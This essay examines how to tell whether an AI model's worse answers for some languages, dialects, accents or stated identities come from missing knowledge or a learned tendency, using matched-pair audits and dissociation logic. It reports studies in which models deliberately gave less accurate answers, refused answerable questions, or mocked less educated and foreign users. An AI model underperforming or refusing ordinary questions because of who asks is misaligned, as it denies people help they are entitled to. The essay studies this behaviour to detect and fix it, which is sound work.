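# Telling competence gaps from learned dispositions in unequal AI behavior

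## What separates a competence gap from a learned disposition?

Large language models, the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, do not serve everyone equally well. A question may get a better answer in English than in Swahili, or a fuller one when the user seems to be a doctor than when the user seems to have little schooling. Such a difference can be a competence gap, meaning the model lacks the knowledge or skill that one group's requests need. It can also be a learned disposition, a tendency acquired in training to respond differently to a group or language although the model could respond equally well. The worse answer alone rarely shows which of the two caused it.

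Psychologists have methods for separating what a person can do from what the person tends to do. These methods rest on assumptions about human minds, and some of those assumptions hold better for language models than others do.

### One bad answer, four causes

Suppose two parents ask an assistant how much of a common fever medicine a 12-kilogram child may take in a day. The parent who writes in English gets the right number, but the one who writes in Swahili gets a friendly, vague reply with no number. Why does the Swahili reply leave out the number?

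The model may lack the ability because its training included little Swahili text about medicines. If nothing in the model connects the Swahili wording to the dosing rule, no reasonable rewording of the question would produce the figure.

The model may have the ability but use it unreliably. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model that gives the right figure six times in ten will leave four parents in ten without it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, treats capability as the probability of a correct answer. A task is out of reach when that probability is practically zero and reliably solvable when it passes a chosen threshold. In between, results vary from one attempt to the next, so a diagnosis from a few tries is risky. A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 82 percent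 of the time, but it will succeed at least once in a hundred attempts about 87 percent of the time. Whether that success counts as an ability or a lucky guess depends on where one puts the threshold.

The model would have a learned disposition if it were able to give the figure in Swahili every time but sent Swahili-speaking users to a clinic instead because training had rewarded that.

Sometimes a bad result comes from the test rather than the model. If an auditor's translation dropped the child's weight, a vague answer was sensible. In a large automated test, the grading program may miss a correct figure that the reply spells out in words. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which is about using test results to choose new training data, lists ambiguous wording, misread answers and unstable generation as reasons not to treat one failed item as a missing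 capability. It looks instead for a consistent pattern across groups of similar items.

Both causes can contribute to the same gap, and there is no sharp boundary between lacking an ability and having it unreliably. If the model gets the dose right 90 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Swahili, it has the ability in both languages but is less reliable in Swahili. Unless a trained tendency explains the lower rate, it makes sense to call this a competence gap of degree.

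### How training shapes an answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The model learns most of its facts and languages at this stage, so thin coverage of a subject or language in the training text is the obvious source of a competence gap.

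Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on sample conversations. Then they typically have it produce several answers to the same request, ask people to compare them, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely.

Pretraining mostly supplies ability and post-training mostly supplies manners, but either stage can shape both. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models get extra post-training on worked solutions and on formal problems whose answers a computer can check, to make them better at hard problems. Pretraining can also instill tendencies. If misspelled questions in the training text mostly drew curt replies, a base model will tend to continue a misspelled question with a curt reply. Comparing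 a base model with its post-trained version can help show when a tendency arose, but knowing where a tendency came from doesn't settle whether it hides an ability.

The finished model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software draws one, and the process, called sampling, repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. The answer the parent received is therefore one of many the model could have given.

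A model can refuse a request through the same sampling process that produces its other text, because post-training has made openings like "I can't help with that" more probable in some situations. A separate filter may also block an answer that the model has already produced. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) uses the word "harness" for the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools. An audit through a public website tests the model and all this code together, so a bad answer there may come from the code rather than the weights.

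### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, because they still know the past tense of "swim". If the same speaker cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin, they lack competence in the language.

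To tell whether a failure reflects a missing competence or some other obstacle, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Firestone gives one case where this overturned the first impression and one where it did not. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern, which might mean that they do not expect unsupported objects to fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they do expect unsupported objects to fall. In the second case, chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family. Nim learned some words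 and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because the difference remained in a fairer test, it is safer to conclude that the competence is missing.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence in a way that can apply to a program, which may not "know" anything in the human sense. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

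They also insist that inferring competence from performance can fail in both directions. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or know the material and fail because of panic. They think language model researchers readily consider the first kind of error but tend to overlook the second. A model may pass a Swahili medical quiz because the quiz was in its training text, or fail one for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge of medicine or Swahili.

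Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of factor that can hide an ability in this way:

- Extra task demands. Hu and Frank tested whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences than when a prompt told the model to name the better one.
- Too little computation. The same model can fail a problem when it must answer at once and solve it when it has room to write out the steps.
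- Interference inside the network. One small network trained on modular arithmetic (the kind of addition a clock face uses) had already formed a general method, but memorized answers kept getting in the way until later training cleared them out.

If giving a model more room to reason closes the gap between its Swahili and English results, the model already had the ability to solve the problem in Swahili. That doesn't show that training taught it to hold anything back from Swahili speakers. The problem may just take more steps in Swahili.

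### What "can" means for a model

"Under ideal conditions" needs a precise definition, because a model will produce almost any output under some condition. If the prompt states the correct dose and asks the model to repeat it, nearly any model will pass.

Philosophers have long analyzed ability with a conditional: a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. Someone who spends the afternoon reading on the beach may be an excellent swimmer, so the fact that she didn't swim is no evidence either way. Similarly, a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which, across many versions of the task, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

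An output counts as a try at a task if aiming at that task explains the output better than aiming at something else does. Trying in this sense does not require a will. A rough behavioral test is that the output should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. The dose should change if the child weighs 15 kilograms instead of 12, but not if the parent writes "good evening" instead of "hello". A reply that recommends a clinic at every weight is therefore not an attempt at the dose, so it should not count as a failed one. Putting the dose in the prompt also fails the test, because the copied figure stays the same when the weight changes.

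In an invented example, an auditor asks a model 100 dosing questions in Swahili and 100 in English. In Swahili the model deflects 40, attempts 60 and gets 54 right. In English it deflects 2, attempts 98 and gets 88 right. Overall accuracy is 54 percent in Swahili and 88 percent in English, but accuracy on attempted questions is about 90 percent in both. The gap seems to come entirely from how often the model attempts questions.

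The model's Swahili score may be too high, because the model may have deflected the hardest questions. The auditor can test for this by checking its English results on the same 40 questions. Two other difficulties are more serious. First, if post-training stops the model from ever attempting the task, there are no attempts to score, and outputs alone cannot distinguish a removed ability from an unused one. Second, a poor answer can still pass the test for whether the model tried. A reply that gives the right dose for the child's weight but omits the warning that other medicines contain the same drug would pass, even if the model could have given a fuller answer.

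What a model can do depends on the conditions, such as how many attempts it gets, whether it has a calculator, and how much working it can write out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* likewise defines solvability relative to a computation budget. Competence is therefore what a model can do under stated, suitable conditions, and deciding which conditions are suitable takes judgment. An auditor can learn something about a model from an ability that appears only after a prompt no parent would ever write, but that ability doesn't help the parent.

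A model has a disposition if a certain cue makes a certain kind of response more probable, much as a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. The word implies no motive in the model and no plan at the company. Suppose the people who rate practice answers slightly prefer cautious replies to medical questions, and most of the Swahili practice questions happen to be medical. The model may come out of training cautious with Swahili questions in general, even though no one decided that it should. Developers instill some dispositions deliberately, such as refusing to help build a bomb. Statistical models can estimate the strength of a disposition separately from ability, but the concept does not depend on them.

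### Single and double dissociation

If ability and disposition separately influence an answer, it should be possible to find cases where one is faulty and the other is not. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage on the mind, built a method around this idea. In a single dissociation, damage impairs a patient's performance on one task but not another. In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

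Here is the same pattern in made-up scores for three language models, all tested in Swahili.

| | Medical quiz, % correct | Open medical questions, % answered without deflecting |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90 | 90 |
| Model A | 88 | 50 |
| Model B | 55 | 86 |

Model A alone shows a single dissociation, because its medical knowledge looks intact but its willingness to answer does not. A disposition to deflect seems the natural explanation, but open questions might also be more easily disrupted than the quiz, so that anything that weakens a model affects them first. Davies's *Double Dissociation* recounts that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber raised this worry about vision and touch in 1955 and proposed double dissociation as the answer. Model B provides the second dissociation. Its quiz score has collapsed while its willingness to answer has hardly changed, so the open questions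 cannot simply be the task that fails first.

Teuber called this kind of evidence conclusive. The philosopher Davies disagrees, arguing that a double dissociation supports separate systems only by inference to the best explanation, and a better explanation may always turn up. Tests also rarely measure just one thing. Kalra (2025), in *Asking the right questions*, makes this point about memory research, where tasks can seldom be "process pure". The table has the same problem. If a model deflects quiz questions too, its quiz score mixes knowledge with willingness to answer.

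### How one process can look like two

In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) made the more damaging objection that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociation.

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) illustrates how damage to one mental resource can look like separate damage to two systems. Two patients have lost part of the same resource and nothing else. One has 75 percent of it left, and the other has 30 percent. On one task, scores fall in proportion to the resource, so the patients score about 75 and 30. On another task the curve is S-shaped: the first 30 percent of loss barely lowers scores, and then they drop steeply, so the patients might score 98 and 10. The first patient does better on the S-curve task than on the proportional one, and the second patient does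 the reverse, although they differ only in how much of the resource they have left.

In those numbers, though, the patient with more of the resource is ahead on both tasks. In the table of models, A beats B on the quiz and B beats A on open questions. A single resource that helps with both tasks cannot produce that pattern, whatever curves relate it to the scores. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof. It assumes that both scores depend on one process and that more of the process never lowers either score. A's better quiz result then means that A has more of the process than B, but B's better result on open questions means that B has more of it than A, which is a contradiction.

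So the objection doesn't apply to a true crossover, provided that more of the process never lowers either score. That is a strong assumption for language models. Suppose a certain kind of safety training makes answers more accurate but also makes the model deflect more often. Models A and B could then differ only in how much of this training they received, with A receiving more.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern called reversed association, in which the two scores move together across one pair of cases and in opposite directions across another. The scores move in opposite directions between A and B. They would move together between A and a new model that scored 40 on the quiz and 30 on open questions, since A does better on both. The single dial cannot produce all three models' scores. If turning it moves both scores in the same direction, it cannot produce both A and B, and if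 it moves them in opposite directions, it cannot produce both A and the new model.

In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij show that a reversed association rules out a single process only if each score always rises, or always falls, as the process increases. If one of the scores can rise and then fall, the reversal rules out nothing. They also show that having more than one process does not mean the processes are independent. For example, suppose a second process is completely determined by the first, as p₂ = −p₁², and a task score is their sum, p₁ − p₁². The score rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, which is enough to create a reversed association with a task that depends on p₂ alone.

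This also doesn't show that a model has separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a sizable literature in which double dissociations emerge from distributed networks that have no separable components in a strong sense, and language models are distributed networks. An audit of unequal answers doesn't require separate parts, because it only has to establish whether the tendency could change while the ability stayed the same.

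Ceilings on scores are a more mundane and probably more common danger. The third task in Bates and colleagues' example is well practiced, and scores on it stay near the top until most of the resource is gone. Two patients therefore look equally unimpaired on it, although one has 75 percent of the resource and the other has 30. An easy quiz can hide a difference in a model's knowledge in the same way. Suppose a model scores 99 percent on an easy medical quiz in English and 98 percent in Swahili, while its answers to open questions are correct 90 and 60 percent of the time. An auditor who concludes from the quiz that the model knows as much in both languages will mistake the 30-point gap in open answers for a disposition. On a harder quiz the model might score 85 and 55 percent, and the dissociation would disappear because both tests would show the same gap.

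Single dissociations deserve less trust than crossovers, partly because they depend on a measure detecting any change that occurs. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare a psychological measure to a barometer. Concluding from a still needle that the air pressure has not changed requires a barometer that never sticks, whereas a double dissociation requires only one whose needle does not systematically move the wrong way. Auditors who rely on "no difference in knowledge" likewise need a test that would detect a difference if there were one. They should at least pick tests on which both groups score well away from 0 and 100. They should also find out how closely the two scores usually go together, because Bates and colleagues show that a strange-looking pair of scores can be quite ordinary when the two measures are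 only loosely related.

### Different repairs, different blame

Telling the causes apart matters because they call for different repairs. If the model lacks Swahili medical knowledge, the developer needs to add more and better Swahili medical text, or give the model a way to look things up. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* uses groups of weak test results to decide what training data to add, which is the right approach for a missing ability. For a learned disposition, more medical text could be wasted, since the model already has the knowledge. The developer instead needs to change the practice conversations, the instructions to raters, or whatever else rewarded the deflection. If the model has the ability but uses it unreliably, sampling with less randomness, or taking a vote across several attempts, may be enough.

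Mistaking one cause for another can also do harm. If a model deflects because it lacks the knowledge, training it to stop will lead it to give parents confident wrong doses instead of referring them to a clinic.

Who is to blame, and for what, also depends on the cause. With a competence gap, the developer can be accused of neglect, because it spent too little on some languages or sold the product to their speakers without a warning. Part of the cause may lie outside the company, since little text may exist in those languages. If a learned disposition arose in post-training, the developer's own choices caused it, and the developer could have found it by comparing answers across groups before release. That is a more serious charge, but it doesn't imply that the developer intended the difference. If the test was faulty, the mistake is the auditor's, and retraining the model in response may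 well make it worse.

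## What does it show when only the user's stated identity changes?

The most direct way to look for a learned disposition is a matched-pair audit, which sends a model the same request twice and changes only a cue about who is asking. Suppose an assistant gives the correct dose to a parent who mentions being a nurse, but a vague reply to a parent who mentions leaving school at fourteen. The same weights produced both replies, so a missing dosing rule cannot explain the difference.

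This inference is much stronger than one from comparing English with Swahili, where the wording of the question changes along with the user. But it only rules out the explanation that the model lacks the relevant fact. The model might still have been confused by the extra text, misheard accented speech, or given a worse answer by chance because its outputs are sampled randomly.

### Voices, landlords and résumés

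Social scientists ran matched pairs long before there were language models. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues in Montreal recorded bilingual speakers reading the same passage in English and in French, then asked listeners to rate each voice for traits such as intelligence. The listeners did not know they were hearing each person twice. If they rated a speaker lower in French, neither the content nor the speaker's character could explain the lower rating. Linguists call this the matched-guise technique, and it works equally well with one speaker using two accents.

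In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a job-application audit in which they had sent employers made-up résumés, some under names like Emily and Greg and others under names like Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés with white-sounding names got about 50 percent more callbacks. Housing researchers ran similar tests by telephone. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviews the researchers Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, and Abdullah recounts that American landlords gave callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before asking about their income.

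Abdullah and Orji ran a matched-guise test on ten openly downloadable language models. They presented the same sentences in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and looked at which words each model used to describe the speaker, such as "reliable" or "irresponsible". Abdullah reasons that any difference had to come from the dialect, because the meaning stayed the same. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the models associate the dialect with bad traits or just read it poorly.

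Auditing a language model for unequal answers is harder than auditing a landlord. A landlord who offers one caller a viewing could obviously have offered it to the next caller too, so the auditor doesn't need to establish the ability. With a language model, that ability is in doubt. But the auditor can ask the same model the same question as often as needed, because the model retains no memory of earlier calls.

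Asking each question several times for each user matters because a single right answer may be luck. Suppose a model gets each question right 90 percent of the time, whoever asks. If each user asks once, the model will be right for user A and wrong for user B on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent of questions. In a 1,000-question test, it would seem to withhold about 90 answers from B, even though it treats both users the same.

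It will also be right for B and wrong for A about 90 times, so what matters is the imbalance between the two counts. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, computes (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of questions answered correctly only for A and c is the number answered correctly only for B. When there is no real difference, the result exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. Counts of 90 and 90 give 0, while 170 and 90 give about 24.6, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

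### One exam, different biographies

Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the education version of this test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They tested for sandbagging, their term for a model endorsing misconceptions or giving wrong information when the user appears less educated. They placed a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" person before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They did not report scores without a biography, and their models were not public, so readers can't tell whether one user got worse answers than normal or the other got better ones.

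Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added the missing baseline, along with English proficiency and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all 2024 models that are now several generations old. Each model answered 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 SciQ science exam questions four times, with a short first-person biography above the question. One biography is of Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another is of Alexei, who fishes and repairs old cars in a small Russian village and writes in broken English. The system prompt contained only an instruction to pick one of the answer choices.

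With these biographies, all three models scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA for less educated users than with no biography, and also for non-native speakers. The broken English is a complication, though, since Alexei differs from Dr. Williams in almost everything. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore wrote a tighter set in which the hobbies and other details stayed identical, the wording stayed very similar, and only education and country changed. These are the percentages of correct answers:

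| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
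| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's SciQ scores are the study's best evidence for a disposition. Compared with its score for an educated American, Claude scored no lower for an educated Iranian and about 2 points lower for a less educated American, but 25 points lower for a less educated Iranian. Claude could clearly answer the science questions, since it gave the right answers to an Iranian with nearly the same biography and a better education. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on SciQ, so not all models of the time had this tendency.

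In another part of the experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues changed only the name in a biography, from a man's to a woman's. Claude's average score on TruthfulQA was 1 to 3 points lower for the women, depending on the country. The effect is small, but the biographies are about as closely matched as a pair can be.

Claude also refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 percent with no biography, 3.01 percent for less educated Americans and 3.77 percent for educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 stayed below 2 percent in every group. A refusal here is any reply that does not endorse one of the answer choices, and it counts as a missed question. Refusals therefore account for some of Claude's lost accuracy, but how much is unclear because the refusal rates pool both tests and several biographies.

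Claude told some users that it could not answer confidently "based on the background you shared", but answered the same question for others. The longer version that Poole-Dayan and colleagues released in 2024 includes a question about which type of bomb gives off an unusually large share of its energy as heat. When the prompt included no biography, Claude answered "nuclear" and explained why. When Alexei asked, Claude said it was not comfortable discussing bombs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

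Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in Claude's responses to less educated users 43.74 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other models. This rate may be a share of refusals rather than of all replies, because they describe coding the models' responses "in the case of refusals". If so, and if the rate holds for less educated foreigners in particular, Claude gave condescending refusals to roughly 5 percent of everything those users asked (0.4374 × the 10.9 percent it refused).

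The examples in the longer version make this unclear again. In one, Claude correctly tells Alexei, in mock-Russian English, that the diagram is a bar graph. That answer isn't a refusal under the study's own definition, so the coding may have included more than refusals, and it would be a mistake to quote 43.74 percent as the share of all answers.

### Distraction, caricature and role-play

Llama 3's scores on SciQ suggest that not every gap reflects prejudice. They fell by at least 11 points with each of the four matched biographies, and they fell further with the educated American's than with the less educated American's. A tendency to give less educated users worse answers can't produce that pattern. More likely, a paragraph about someone's life and hobbies made a small model worse at answering the science question that followed.

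Yet Llama scored between 89 and 91 percent on SciQ when the biographies came from real PhD students, with names and places changed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that whether a biography was human-written or generated made no systematic difference. That is hard to reconcile with a 22-point gap between two sets of highly educated Americans. The gap may be due to length, since the sample PhD biographies are only a few sentences long, or to the hobbies.

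The biographies are also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. Few people describe their village, their fishing and their old car before asking about ovulation, and a model might respond differently because the message is unusual.

Role-play is a related explanation that deserves more attention. Several replies in the longer version read as though Claude was playing the person in the biography. One begins with a stage direction about speaking in broken English, then describes what people do "in my village". The prompt placed a first-person text above a question without indicating that the person in the text was the one asking. If Claude was imitating Alexei, then its ignorance about inflation was part of the role. That would still be a learned tendency, and it would still leave the user without an answer. But it could be fixed by labeling the biography as information about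 the user, which is far easier than retraining how the model treats people with little schooling. Role-play can't explain the refusals that address the user and cite the user's background, so those remain the clearest sign of a disposition toward the person.

An auditor can test most of these rival explanations by adding a few conditions. The most useful is an irrelevant paragraph of the same length and style as the biographies, such as one about a garden. Suppose a model scores 95 percent with no added text, 88 with the garden paragraph, 88 with the neuroscientist's biography and 80 with the fisherman's. Then 7 of the 15 points lost with the fisherman's biography come from adding any text at all, and only the other 8 can be attributed to what it says about him. Comparing his score only with the no-text baseline would nearly double the apparent effect of his identity.

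Paraphrasing the biographies helps show whether an accident of wording lowered the score. If ten differently written biographies of less educated users all lower it, the stated schooling is probably the cause, whereas a drop with only one of them suggests a problem with that biography. Claude's SciQ score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user in the matched set and by about 16 in another set, so the size of the drop clearly depends on the text.

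Repeated sampling shows whether a model's accuracy on an individual question depends on the user's stated identity. If the model answers correctly in 19 of 20 attempts for the neuroscientist and 4 of 20 for the fisherman, it has learned the fact, and the gap is not just random variation. Four runs, as in this study, are enough for averages over a thousand questions, but they provide little evidence about any single question.

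### Stating an identity and sounding like one

Real users rarely state their education or race, but a model may respond to how they write instead. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some conditions the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with White or Singaporean. In others the user didn't mention identity but wrote the instruction in AAVE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. The Wikipedia text stayed the same, so the dialect is very unlikely to have made the subject matter harder to understand.

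Qwen never refused. Gemma refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were White, but it rarely refused when the instruction was in dialect. Haq and Saldías interpret this as a "dialect jailbreak", in which explicit identity words trigger safety training but dialect does not.

Their own breakdown suggests something more mundane. Of the 1,743 replies they counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. In the other 1,705, Gemma sidestepped the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Users who declared a Black identity received 630 of these evasions, AAVE users 116, standard English users with no declared identity 95, and Singlish users 16. That leaves 848 for users who declared a White or Singaporean identity. Each condition had about 2,200 replies, so the evasion rate was around 4 percent for standard English with no declared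 identity, 19 percent on average when the user declared a White or Singaporean identity, and 29 percent when the user declared a Black one.

So most of the gap between stating an identity and leaving it out appears for White and Singaporean users too. AAVE did not lower the rate compared with plain standard English, so it looks like a jailbreak only when compared with the conditions that declare an identity. Asking for the full prompt is a fairly natural response to half a sentence from Wikipedia, so many of these evasions may be misunderstandings unrelated to safety. A biography that mentioned the sales job but not race would have helped to separate these effects, but the design did not include one.

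This criticism doesn't apply to the difference between "Black" and "White", because those two prompts differ in one word. Haq and Saldías also point to 706 sentence openings that Gemma completed for some profiles and evaded for others. Gemma could evidently complete them, although some of the 706 would have switched between completion and evasion by chance.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The researchers signaled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, a history of earlier conversations, or a translation of the whole request into AAVE. For each prompt, they measured how much the cue changed the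 answer compared with using no cue.

The models' answers depended more on how the prompt signaled a user's race than on which race it signaled. The shifts in answers had an average correlation of only about 0.66 across different types of cue for Black users, compared with about 0.98 between Black and White users signaled by the same type of cue. If the models were responding to race as such, different cues for Black users should have shifted the answers in similar ways.

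The direction of the bias was also unstable. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which racial group did better. An auditor who relied on one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported about 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender. A published finding that a model "disadvantages Black users", based only on names, might therefore not hold with other cues.

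Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. LLaMA-3.1 guessed "Black" for 99.4 percent of prompts with an explicit Black label but for only 14.5 percent of prompts in AAVE. OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet AAVE shifted its outcomes by 4 to 8 percent, the largest dialect effect of any model. Something in the wording, possibly its reading level, changed OLMo2's advice without any detectable inference about race. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations, even after the researchers accounted for the cued race and the race the model inferred. But a model's stated guess is weak evidence of what it represents internally, and probes may give better evidence.

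This might make the dialect effect a competence gap for OLMo2. Putting a question into AAVE changes its wording, so the model may have understood it less well, and a matched pair built on dialect can't rule that out by itself. A simple check is to have the model restate each dialect question in standard English and then answer its own restatement in a fresh conversation. If the restatements are accurate and their answers match those to the standard English questions, the model understood the dialect but the original wording still changed its answers. If the restatements are inaccurate, the model needs more training on the dialect.

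A model that responds only to wording can still treat groups unequally. If it gives curt answers to a certain phrase, and one group uses that phrase more often, that group gets curt answers more often. The effect on the group is nearly the same whether or not the model inferred anyone's identity, but the distinction is important to an auditor because telling the model to ignore race would not change how it responds to the phrase.

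### Misheard or marked down?

The comprehension problem is especially serious with speech. When a model that takes audio gives a worse answer to an accented question, it may have misrecognized the words, or it may have recognized them correctly and given a worse answer because of the accent.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) keeps the content of a spoken request constant and varies the accent. Helpfulness scores on a five-point scale showed no overall effect of accent. But when a judge had to choose between replies to two accents, the replies to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6 percent of the time and lost to those for every other accent. For respectfulness, 88 percent of comparisons were ties. So the models were similarly polite to everyone but somewhat less helpful to some speakers. One would expect this pattern if the models missed a word or two, but also if they had a subtle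 learned disposition to help those speakers less.

Choosing between these explanations requires measuring speech comprehension separately. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) does this for eight speech models before examining how they use vocal cues about the speaker. Most of the models transcribed speech and answered questions about it with similar accuracy across demographic groups. The exception was DeSTA2.5, whose performance dropped the most on accented audio. In *VIBE* (2026), a separate test of open-ended answers, a DeSTA model's answers also shifted the most with accent, on two collections of recordings. This suggests that poor speech comprehension accounts for at least part of the model's apparent bias. That explanation is weaker for models that transcribe every accent well.

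An auditor can also test for the accent gap using only the recordings that the model transcribes perfectly, and then again using their transcripts as text. If the gap disappears in both tests, the model was mishearing. If it remains with the recordings but disappears with the text, the sound of the voice caused it.

Even then, something in the audio other than the accent may explain the difference. People with different accents also differ in loudness, pitch and pace, and *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) raises the concern that models which grade speech use such features as shortcuts for judging quality. Lambert removes much of this variation by using one speaker for both versions. Kim, Yoo and colleagues remove all of it in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* by pairing an identical recording of a native speaker with different faces and asking models to judge the speaker's proficiency.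 A face can't make a word harder to hear, so if one face gets a lower score, the model is marking the speaker down because of the face. They report a cultural asymmetry between their English and Korean settings, so a result from one language may not carry over to another.

Ordinary instability can also be mistaken for an accent effect. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) measures how much nine models' answers to the same 400 questions vary as the accent, language, speaker's gender and order of the answer options change. Within a model family, the smaller model's answers tended to vary slightly more. If reordering the options changes a model's answers as much as changing the accent does, the accent effect probably needs no special explanation.

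### Adapted or worse?

An assistant is sometimes right to answer users differently. A twelve-year-old who asks how vaccines work should get shorter sentences than a medical student. To exclude such cases, Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, so that any difference between groups counts as bias. Their salary prompts, for instance, include the job, the city and the applicant's experience. When those are the same, suggesting a lower figure to one group isn't helpful.

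Education is harder to interpret, because it can be a good reason to change an explanation. The multiple-choice format helps here because a model can adapt its wording to Alexei, but choosing the wrong answer doesn't help him. Claude's 25-point loss on SciQ therefore means he got worse service, whatever one thinks of personalization. The bar graph reply is different because Alexei got the correct answer, along with an insulting imitation of his English. Evaluating that reply requires scoring both accuracy and condescension.

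Comparisons of open-ended answers need to measure quality as well as difference. *VIBE* finds the largest accent shifts in advice and the smallest in reviews of job candidates, but a shift in advice could be an improvement, a decline or neither. Haq and Saldías score replies by their resemblance to Wikipedia, which would penalize a good simplification. A better test starts from a list of what any user needs from the answer. For the fever medicine, the list would be the correct dose for the child's weight, the maximum per day and the warning about other medicines with the same ingredient. A simpler reply that includes all of this is an adaptation, but a friendly reply that omits the warning for the parent who left school early is still worse service.

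Auditors can ask users which of the two replies they prefer when the replies differ only in tone, but this is risky when they differ in content. A parent who has never heard of the warning won't notice that it's missing, and may well prefer the shorter reply. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that the problem arose this way during post-training, when raters with little expertise in a subject rewarded answers that confirmed what they already believed, and the model learned to give less accurate answers to people who seemed to resemble those raters.

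## When answers are worse in one language, is the knowledge missing?

Unequal answers are harder to explain when the language changes than when only the user's stated identity changes. Translating the fever-medicine question into Swahili changes every word the model reads, how much similar text it saw in training, and the language it has to state the dose in. A worse answer in Swahili is therefore weak evidence both about how the model treats Swahili speakers and about whether it knows the dose.

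The model may never have learned the dosing rule. It may have learned the rule from English text but be unable to reach it from a Swahili question. Or it may reach the rule from Swahili with more random error, so that the right dose appears in some replies and not in others. Asking several times in each language helps to tell these apart:

| State of the fact | Repeated answers in English | Repeated answers in Swahili |
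|---|---|---|
| Never learned | No better than guesses | No better than guesses |
| Learned, but out of reach from Swahili | Mostly right | No better than guesses, or the same wrong dose each time |
| Within reach, but with more random error | Mostly right | Right more often than any single wrong dose |

### Asking ten times instead of once

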